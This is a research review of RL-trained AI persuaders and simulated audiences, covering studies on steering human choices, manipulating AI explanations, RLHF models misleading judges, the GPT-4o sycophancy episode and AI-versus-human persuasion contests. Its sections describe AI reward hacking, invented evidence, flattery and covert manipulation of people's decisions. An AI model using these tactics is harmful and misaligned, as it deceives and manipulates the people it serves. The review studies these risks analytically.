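| | Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Choose the best of 12 replies at each turn | Update the weights with IPO |
| Human data | 56,283 conversations | Argument ratings already used for imitation |
| Format | Conversation of up to 10 turns | One written text per issue |
| People compared | About 19,300 | 351 |
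| Estimated gain | 0.15 standard deviations | 0.03 standard deviations |

The smaller study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. With about 175 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of IPO runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, which includes 0.15. A study of that size has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gain of 0.15. This comparison is approximate because Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's answers over ten issues, which reduces noise. They acknowledge that their result doesn't prove IPO has no effect.

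The training data contained little useful information for IPO. Each pair compared the reactions of different readers, so one argument may have ranked higher only because its reader was easier to persuade. IPO also learned from the same arguments as the imitation stage. When the researchers chose the training settings, they used a language model to check that the output was coherent, not that it was persuasive.

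Other results from the study are hard to explain. Personalised texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by about 6 percentage points. The group averages also differ from a supplementary analysis, in which GPT-4 did clearly better than the neutral text, and IPO clearly worse than imitation, for people with typical starting attitudes. The study was also not preregistered. For these reasons, it is weak evidence against preference training, and it doesn't directly test simulated audiences because the preferences came from people.

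### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a persuader by RL against a simulated audience and then measured its effect on people's attitudes with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes, but they trained the persuader only by imitation and used the reward model only to choose among replies. El and Zou used a training method simpler than RL and measured which sales text people preferred. Dalmiere and colleagues cite a 2022 system that Mishra and colleagues trained by RL with a reward for persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition, but the result they cite is a donation rate. An advertising trial on Facebook used RL but measured clicks.

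The missing experiment would not need to be unusually large. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk to either the original model or the same model after RL. If results varied between individuals as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' surveys, about 1,400 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.3 pp, which selection achieved with open models. Detecting a 1 pp gain, which may be more realistic for a model that is already very persuasive, would take about 7,300 people.

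## Experiments on people: steering decisions and winning approval

Researchers have already run something close to the missing experiment, but they measured choices instead of attitudes. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used RL to train a program, which they call an adversary, against a learned model of human choices, then tested it on new people. The adversary used no language and steered people by controlling which of their choices would be rewarded.

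### Training on a model of people's choices

In the main task, a person chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means they earned a cent and a sad face means they did not. Before each choice, the adversary sets whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. Its aim is to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

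The adversary's task would be trivial if it could put every reward on the target, so the rules require each square to carry exactly 25 rewards. But people see only the result for the square they choose, so the adversary can place a reward on the other square without their noticing.

Dezfouli and colleagues built the adversary in four steps.

1. They took the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary and fitted a small recurrent network, which has a memory that it updates after each choice. The network predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
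2. They froze this network and trained the adversary on it by RL. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated person chose the target, and it could read the network's memory.
3. They tried many training settings, ran each resulting adversary 2,000 times against the frozen network and kept the best one.
4. They ran that adversary on 157 new people. The frozen network followed each person's real choices, which gave the adversary a running estimate of what the person had learned.

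The simulated people chose the target 76.4% of the time and the real people chose it 70% of the time. With no preference, both figures would be 50%, so the sim-to-real transfer was

$$\frac{70 - 50}{76.4 - 50} \approx 0.76$$

About three quarters of the gain survived, though this estimate is fairly rough. If individual results had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, sampling error alone would give a range of about 67% to 85%.

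The researchers suggest that some of the loss came from differences between the people they modelled and the people they tested. Another result supports the idea that the simulator, not the training method, caused the loss. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 artificial learners that followed Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. The adversary got the network fitted to these learners to choose the target option 73.8% of the time, and the learners themselves 73.4% of the time, so almost all of the gain transferred.

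Against the model of people, the adversary first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary used up the other square's rewards while they weren't choosing it. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person there, and did so more often for a while if they strayed. If a simulated person tended to switch back after an unrewarded try, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left that square.

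These tactics depended on the right simulator. The adversary trained on Q-learners steered the network fitted to people towards the target option in only 58.1% of choices. Dan and Loewenstein, who devised the task, had found the same problem in simulations with a Q-learner in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A schedule optimised for that learner drew 64% of its choices to the target, while one optimised for a different model drew 53%. Putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last drew 55%, so optimising against the wrong model was worse than using a rule of thumb.

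### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks.

| Task | People modelled | People tested | What the adversary controlled | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between squares | 484 | 157 | Which choices paid | 70% chose the target |
| Holding back a response | 770 | 139 | When the rare "don't press" signals appeared | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
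| Trust game | 232 | 209 and 155 | How much money to return | Higher earnings, or a smaller gap in earnings, depending on the aim |

In the second task, people press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the signals and had no data on how the person was doing. It caused about 23% more errors than a random order did, mainly by placing more of the rare signals late in the session, when people were already more likely to slip. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, because they had collected the random-order data earlier to fit the network.

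The trust game comes closer to a social relationship. In each of 10 rounds, a person receives 20 units of money and decides how much to send to the adversary. The adversary receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random. Another, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, produced a smaller earnings gap than the random partner did. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

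### Human designers did about as well

The two-square task also allows a rare comparison with human experts. Dan and Loewenstein had devised it for a competition in which research teams designed reward schedules under the same 25-reward rule and tested them on people. Some entries adapted to each person's choices, as the adversary did, and others were fixed in advance.

*Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competitors, describes an adaptive reward schedule based on a hunch that people like to feel they have worked out the pattern. The designers had noticed this while testing earlier schedules on colleagues. They made the target option give rewards at regular, gradually lengthening intervals, and disrupted the pattern whenever the person chose the other option.

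| Schedule | Who made the choices | Chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| RL adversary | Network fitted to people | 76.4% |
| RL adversary | People | 70% |
| RaCaS, designed by hand | People | 69.8% |
| The same designers' best fixed schedule | People | About 64% |

The RL adversary therefore did about as well as the best hand-designed schedule, though nobody tested the two on the same group of people. Steering 70% of choices, against a 50% baseline, isn't evidence of superhuman skill at this task.

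Accounts differ on which approach won the competition. RaCaS's designers report that it beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' paper, concludes that the most successful approach used a quantitative model. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, that model was CATIE, which combines several known habits of human choice, such as following trends and repeating the last action. The organisers' conclusion may apply only to fixed schedules. Either way, an accurate, human-written theory of choice competed well with general-purpose learning.

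In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) later analysed how adversarial rewards affect the person making the choices. They fitted networks with only four memory units, small enough to inspect directly, and calculated where a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. When that event was an unrewarded choice, adversarial rewards moved this point from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, or from choosing an option 44% of the time to 75%. This suggests that the adversary changed how people responded to missing a reward, as well as nudging single choices.

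George and colleagues also found that 36% of people resisted, and that a person's starting tendencies predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). Part of that correlation may be an artefact. If susceptibility means change from the starting point, errors in measuring the starting point will produce a negative correlation even when starting tendencies and susceptibility are unrelated.

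### Why two buttons are easier than a conversation

Only four events are possible on each turn of the two-square task, because a person chooses left or right and either gets a reward or doesn't. The 484 people made about 48,000 choices, so the network had thousands of examples of each event to learn from. The adversary can only arrange these events in new orders (Dan and Loewenstein count about $6 \times 10^{46}$ possible fixed schedules), whereas a persuader can create a new kind of event with every sentence.

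The human model can also be very small. In Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement, the best network had 10 memory units for this task and three for the trust game. Each person made 100 choices, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' participants provided one change of opinion per conversation. People also have no prior commitment to either square, so the model doesn't need to capture how they defend their beliefs.

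Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the network's predictions may fail if the adversary pushes people into situations missing from the original data. They kept their networks small partly for this reason, and they suggest retraining on people's reactions to the adversary if the first attempt fails. The 76% transfer is probably a favourable case for strong optimisation, and it would be risky to assume the same share for a persuader that can use language freely.

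### Changing the explanation and leaving the advice alone

A task with words and real-world judgments lies somewhere between the two. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people making decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation showing how much each feature or word had supposedly contributed to it.

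For each task, Li and Yin fitted a small network to 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people. The network predicted decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then started from random explanation scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The altered explanation had to support the AI's original recommendation overall, but it no longer had to reflect the AI's reasons. This method follows the network's gradients directly instead of using RL, but it optimises against the same kind of simulated audience.

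In one set of experiments, the researchers tried to make new participants' decisions less fair, for example by nudging them to predict incomes above $50,000 for men and below it for women. They measured unfairness by the gaps between groups in false positives and in false negatives. Compared with two standard types of explanation, the altered explanations clearly increased the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks, and the false-negative gap in the biased-text task. The increase in the toxic-text task was only marginally significant. The manipulation therefore had some effect in every task, but not on every measure.

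The same method could also help people. When Li and Yin used it to steer participants toward the decisions that a combination of human and AI judgment favoured, participants became more accurate in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, which involved toxic text, they were already more than 80% accurate.

People mostly failed to notice the manipulation. They rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones, although in the toxic-text task they trusted the AI less with the harmful version than with one standard type. Li and Yin don't compare the size of the predicted effects with the human results, so the share of the predicted effect that carried over to people is unknown. Their study does show that 630 to 1,200 recorded decisions can be enough to find effective manipulations when the persuader controls only a few numbers or highlighted words.

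### Winning approval for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) moved from scores to full written arguments. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common practice of training chatbots against a reward model built from human ratings, makes answers better or only more convincing.

They used two tasks and three stand-ins for human approval. In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. One stand-in was a reward model trained on chatbot users' general preferences. Another was a reward model trained on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, in which people judged arguments about such texts.

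In the second task, a model of the same size wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness, which required passing every test, had a lower correlation with people's verdicts (0.49).

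The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the text answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which answers came from the trained model. They could consult the original text or run their own tests.

| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
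|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Text questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either, since the judges used the full three minutes for both models' text answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

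In its arguments, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly, contradicted itself less and made subtler logical errors. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant.

### A hack that transferred

This is reward hacking if the goal is correctness. Unlike the repeated lines and stray brackets, which fooled only a model judge, it also worked on people, and the programming task shows most clearly why.

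The simulated judge ran two easy tests, and the human judges typically ran a few easy ones too. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on hard ones can pass both checks. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the human judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on the tests that the model had learned to pass.

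The reward had a flaw that people share, so optimising against it also exploited that flaw in people. As a check, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so RL by itself was not the cause.

For a persuader whose aim is approval, the same result counts as successful transfer. The share that transferred can't be calculated as it was for the two squares, because the paper does not report a simulated approval rate to compare with the human one. The researchers also didn't ask skilled people to argue for the same wrong answers, so the gains can't show whether the persuasion was superhuman.

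### The challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code and found serious problems with the text task. The reward models did not receive the text that the questions were about, so they could reward plausible arguments but could not check them. The model being trained received only the opening of each text. When GPT-4o compared the shortened texts with the full ones, it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question.

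A model that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by sounding better. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups, the text task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the texts again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. That pattern therefore depended on other details of the set-up as well as on the missing text.

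The programming result is better supported. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat any of the experiments with human judges.

In a reply published with Chandna and colleagues' forum version, the original researchers say they chose to leave the text out to simulate people who have no time to check a long document. They add that they never rewarded deception directly. The critics answer that the paper did not mention this choice and presented the set-up as standard practice.

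The critics are convincing about ordinary chatbot training, where a developer who gives both models the necessary information may get more accurate answers instead of more misleading ones. Their objection is weaker for persuasion training, where the reward often comes from a listener that can't check the facts. Arguments optimised for reward models that had no access to the text still misled human judges who had access to it.

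## Deployed systems trained on models of clicks and engagement

Companies with millions of users log clicks, purchases, replies and return visits, so they can learn how people react to a message without recruiting participants. A model fitted to these logs can serve as a simulated audience. Several companies have optimised systems against such models and then tested them on real customers. Most of them measured engagement, meaning how much people click, reply or come back. Engagement can rise without anyone changing their mind, so these deployments are better evidence about sim-to-real transfer than about persuasion.

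### Facebook ads written for clicks

Meta's software for advertisers takes an ad's text and suggests new versions. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions, and Facebook's delivery system favours those that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write these suggestions.

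1. The researchers collected ads for which advertisers had written several texts but kept the image, title and target audience the same. Each text had at least 2,000 views.
2. They formed about 7 million pairs and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click.
3. They started from a Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate good rewrites of ads, and used PPO to raise its score.

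The training objective adds one term to the standard expression:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\Big]$$

The last term subtracts a penalty for every token. The researchers added it because the model tended to write ever longer ads.

Even with both penalties, PPO kept raising the score after the ad text had started to become irrelevant or repetitive, which the researchers attribute to overoptimisation. They chose which version of the model to keep using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments.

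The reward model was not very accurate. On new pairs, it picked the text with more clicks about 57% of the time, close to the 59% that the best language model achieved in Chen, Chen and Li's Reddit test. If scores and click rates are normally distributed, an accuracy of $A$ implies a correlation between them of $\sin(\pi(A-\tfrac{1}{2}))$, or about 0.22 here. Noise in the click data must explain some of the errors. If two texts have the same true click-through rate of 3% and get 2,000 views each, chance alone makes their measured rates differ by around 0.5 percentage points. The model may therefore have predicted true effects better than the 57% suggests.

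The ads AdLlama produced worked better on the public. From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model that its RL training started from. Click-through rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.0296), or two extra clicks per thousand views. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%. Comparing total clicks and views without adjusting for differences between advertisers gives a gain of 13%. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but the design is the right one for this question because it compares the same model before and after RL against a simulated audience.

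The trial tested the combined effect of better texts and advertisers' choices among them. Advertisers with AdLlama did not create more ads, but they made 18.5% more text versions (19.9 per advertiser instead of 16.8). That gave Facebook's delivery system more versions to choose from, which could have raised click-through even if the average text was no better.

More clicks also need not mean more sales. Jiang and colleagues call click-through a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a clear signal. A 6.7% rise in clicks would produce no extra sales if purchases per click fell by 6.3%, which could happen if the new texts mostly attracted curious people who did not intend to buy. No one measured what the viewers believed about the products, either.

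The trial didn't compare AdLlama with expert copywriters, so it can't show that AdLlama was superhuman. AdLlama beat a small model trained on rewrites by a larger language model and hired writers.

### Simulated shoppers

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, had tested RL against simulated customers several years earlier. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes using this method to improve the site's search engine, which influences purchases by determining which products people see first.

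The researchers had the search engine follow a random policy for some customers and recorded about 400 million interactions. One network learned to generate customers with search requests, and another learned whether such customers would buy something, turn the page or leave. A third network was trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones, and the simulated customers earned a reward when it couldn't. The researchers then trained the search engine on these customers, giving it a reward of 1 for each purchase.

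An ordinary RL algorithm did well in the simulation and poorly on the real site. Simulated customers were most realistic when the engine behaved much as it had in the recorded data. But the researchers could not apply a KL penalty, because the policy behind such data is often unavailable. They noticed that the recorded actions, which are lists of numbers that control the ranking, were mostly small, so they reduced the reward for large ones:

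$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+\rho\,\max\{\lVert a\rVert-\mu,\;0\}}$$

With the settings $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an action of size 0.51 earns two thirds of the original reward. On the real site, the engine trained with this penalty consistently sold more than the one trained without it. Customers bought something on 10.1% of its result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two engines that had learned directly from past purchases, and revenue rose by more than 2%.

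The simulated customers also went out of date. Shi and colleagues trained an engine in a simulation of one day's customers and tested it in simulations built from later data, where its advantage over a random policy shrank with time. When they simulated customers with a simpler method that just copied recorded behaviour, the engine did worse than random after a month. A persuader trained on last year's audience might face the same problem, since public opinion changes, and so do the arguments people have already heard.

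As in Dezfouli and colleagues' two-square game, the narrow set of actions probably made transfer easier.

### Haggling with hotels

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel site, has deployed a system that phones hotel managers and tries to persuade them to lower their prices to match a competitor's. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training it with a method they call Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), which combines several rewards.

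The main reward comes from a model trained on 6,632 comparisons between replies, many of them by language experts and human negotiators. A language model also judges style, emotional tone and progress through the company's procedure, and simple rules check prices, format and forbidden terms. The software adds the judge's score to the rules' score, limits the total $E$ to between −100 and 100, and uses it to scale the main reward:

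$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

The sign matches that of the main reward. A reply that earns 2 from the reward model gets 3 if $E$ is 50 and 1 if $E$ is −50. The judge and rules can double a reward or cancel it, but they can't make a negative reward positive. This limits how much a persuader can gain by exploiting them.

Instead of using a KL penalty, the team watches for failures, such as an agent that negotiates only one of several prices in a call. It then edits the judge's instructions or adds a rule, and continues training. These manual corrections serve the same purpose as fresh data, which delays overoptimisation, but they address only the exploits that someone notices.

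In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the new agent succeeded in 25.3% of its price negotiations, compared with 19.3% for Fliggy's previous system. More managers also replied to the agent's opening line (58.9%, up from 46.7%). The success rate divided by the reply rate was about 41% for the old system and 43% for the new one. Had that ratio stayed at 41%, the extra replies alone would have produced roughly 85% of the gain in the success rate. This is a rough estimate because one call can cover several negotiations, and the additional managers who stayed on the line may have been harder to convince. Still, much of the improvement seems to have come from the agent sounding human enough that managers didn't hang up.

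The previous system was an older kind of dialogue software that recognises a caller's intent, so the live test doesn't isolate the effect of RL. A smaller comparison does, but it relied on ratings from three experts, who scored 30 conversations on a five-point scale. They gave the untrained model 3.43, a version trained with GRPO 4.30 and the REPO version 4.63. Training with plain PPO made the model worse.

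Zeng and colleagues write that a success rate of about 25% is "comparable to human BD performance", referring to the business development staff who normally make these calls. They give no success rate for those staff and did not randomly assign any calls to them. Even if the claim is correct, it means only that the system performs about as well as ordinary employees.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

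Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on the app's records. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, and another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one. The chatbot drafted four replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. The paper's results come from this best-of-n selection, though the company planned to use PPO later.

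In live tests, selection lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. A month-long test with groups of at least 10,000 new users found that longer conversations and loyal users are different goals:

| Reward model predicts that the user | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
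| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that predicted retries barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many extra users as the model that predicted continuation. A reply can keep someone typing, for instance by ending on a question, without making the app more enjoyable. Two measures of engagement can therefore diverge, so neither is a safe substitute for measuring something as different as a change of belief.

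The results fit the theory of best-of-n selection well. By the formula for normal errors, going from four candidates to 16 should add 1.87 times as much as going from four to eight. The measured gains in conversation length were 13.6% and 6.9%, a ratio of 1.97, with no sign of overoptimisation. (The paper has an unfilled placeholder where the first figure's margin of error should be.)

Between 62,000 and 24 million examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold larger reward model added only 5.

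### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user approval happened at OpenAI. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

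OpenAI trains its chat models by RL with several reward signals. An update to GPT‑4o added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

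In a live test before the release, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The live test could hardly have exposed the sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause it.

The episode resembles what Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users a few months earlier, but it is weaker evidence about cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and published no measurements of how much each contributed.

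### When engagement turns into persuasion

A persuader tries to move people in a direction someone has chosen. Training for engagement sets no such direction, and the easiest way to please people is often to agree with them. Huang found that real users push back more than twice as often when a chatbot challenges their opinion as when it endorses it. If challenges also make people leave, a chatbot trained for engagement will learn to avoid the disagreements that persuasion requires.

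Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training for engagement also trains persuasion when persuasive replies tend to get more engagement than others. This condition almost always holds in advertising, because ads are meant to persuade people to click. But clicking is a small act, so a model's success at getting clicks is little evidence of whether it could get someone to change their vote.

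A system can also be rewarded later for persuasion, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot was when it encouraged undecided users. A shopping assistant might similarly learn to oversell if customers who buy something return to the app more often than those who don't.

Engagement also increases a persuader's reach, though not its skill. If 30% more users are still active after a month, a chatbot that promotes a particular view can present it to more people, and more often.

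A company that wanted a persuader could use the same training methods with different data. It would mostly lack records of what people believed before and after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had 56,283 conversations with such records, which is near the bottom of the range of dataset sizes that Irvine and colleagues tested. On Irvine and colleagues' fitted line, 62,000 examples lengthened conversations by only about 4%. The comparison is loose, because Hackenburg and colleagues used a far stronger reward model and predicted a different outcome. But it suggests that a company able to ask millions of users for their opinions could build a much better simulated audience than any researcher has so far.

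### Simulated audiences for sale

Companies without such data can now rent a simulated audience. The largest seller, Simile, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Its customers test products and brands on AI copies of consumers. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, which is a persuasion problem. Aaru simulates survey respondents for clients such as the consultancy EY and is worth nearly $1 billion, according to *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Artificial Societies sells the product closest to a training environment for persuaders. Its *February 2025 Update* (2025) introduced Reach, a tool that lets people test and refine LinkedIn posts on a simulation of their own followers.

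The accuracy figures these companies advertise mostly concern surveys.

| Product | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simile's underlying research | People's answers to a long-running US survey | 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers |
| Aaru | 53 questions from EY's survey of 3,600 wealthy investors | Median rank correlation of 0.90, average gap of 7.1 pp |
| Artificial Societies | 1,000 survey questions | 86% overlap with human answers, where a second human sample would reach 91% |
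| Reach | Engagement with LinkedIn posts | 72–89% accuracy |

Only the last row is about reactions to messages, and the company's update doesn't define accuracy or give the number of posts. The test behind Artificial Societies' 86% score compared opinions at a single moment, though the company tells customers the score means they can "reliably test how a decision shifts opinion". Aaru's average gap of 7.1 pp is also large compared with the 2.3 pp that selecting replies added in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Such errors might cancel when a customer compares two messages on the same simulated people, but the comparisons in the table don't test this.

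Simile's 85% comes from academic work by its founders. People took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and the simulations matched their first answers 85% as well as the people did when they retook it, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Agreement was weaker in economic games, where choices have consequences, with a correlation of 0.66. Artificial Societies, a competitor, says that as of July 2026 it knew of no published validation of Simile's commercial product. The polling company Gallup, Simile's partner, says its own checks on agents built from about 1,000 interviews are at an early stage.

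Aaru presents some of its errors as successes. In EY's survey, 82% of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, while Aaru's simulation predicted 43%. Aaru points to industry studies in which only 20–30% actually do. The simulation may therefore reflect behaviour better than the survey does, and Fortune (2026) reports that Aaru trains on outcomes such as election results and purchases for that purpose. But the test is hard to fail if matching the survey counts as accuracy and missing it counts as a better prediction of behaviour. Election results are harder to reinterpret, and Huxiu cites Aaru's wrong forecast of the 2024 US presidential election as evidence that reproducing the past is different from predicting the future.

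Outside tests are less favourable. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, ran four experiments with popular industry methods and answered, "Not in any way we've tried." They did not test these firms' private systems, and they published the study through Verasight, a survey company that would lose business to simulated respondents. Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs had more positive results, with a method that reached about 90% of human reliability on product surveys. Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, points out that the shoppers in that study answered hypothetical questions, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts purchases.

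None of the three companies appears to have published an account of training a persuader by RL against its simulated audience. Simile does use RL, but to train an interviewer to learn as much as possible about a person as quickly as possible. Simile's chief executive, Joon Sung Park, says in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* that the company wants a model that is "as human as possible" and is training one on randomised trials to predict the results of new trials. A model that could predict those results would be a far better source of reward for a persuader than one that only reproduces survey answers.

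Reach comes closer to optimisation. Its makers wrote on the website Product Hunt that it runs 100 tests of a post in parallel. If each test uses a different draft, a user who publishes the winning draft is doing best-of-100 selection against a simulated audience. Any service that scores drafts automatically could also supply the reward for RL, if its owner allowed the many thousands of requests that training would need.

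## Contests with expert human persuaders, and effects outside the laboratory

A claim of superhuman persuasion needs a test against expert human persuaders, whereas companies that optimise a system for clicks or replies usually test it against their own older software. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran such a test in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Their AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers prompted but did not train on a simulated audience.

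### How the contests worked

The first three experiments measured attitudes with ratings before and after a typed conversation, much as many of the same researchers had done in their 2025 study of 19 models. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals. Software matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at that moment or, in the control group, a neutral chatbot. They did not learn whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

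The AI had instructions to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. It moved people by about 13 percentage points more than the control conversation did. The table compares four groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
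| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The debaters had several advantages. They chose the ten proposals by vote, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and a per-conversation bonus based on how they did relative to the AI.

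Group averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, below the AI's 13.9 pp. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates strongly towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three people scored significantly above the AI, but chance would produce about 16 such results if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. An exceptionally talented person might still beat the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople, or anyone the persuadee already knew and trusted.

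### Coaching and a speed limit

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

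After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still led by 4.1 pp. Its lead over the same class of debaters in the first experiment had been 6.0 pp. (The 4.6 pp in the table is lower because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

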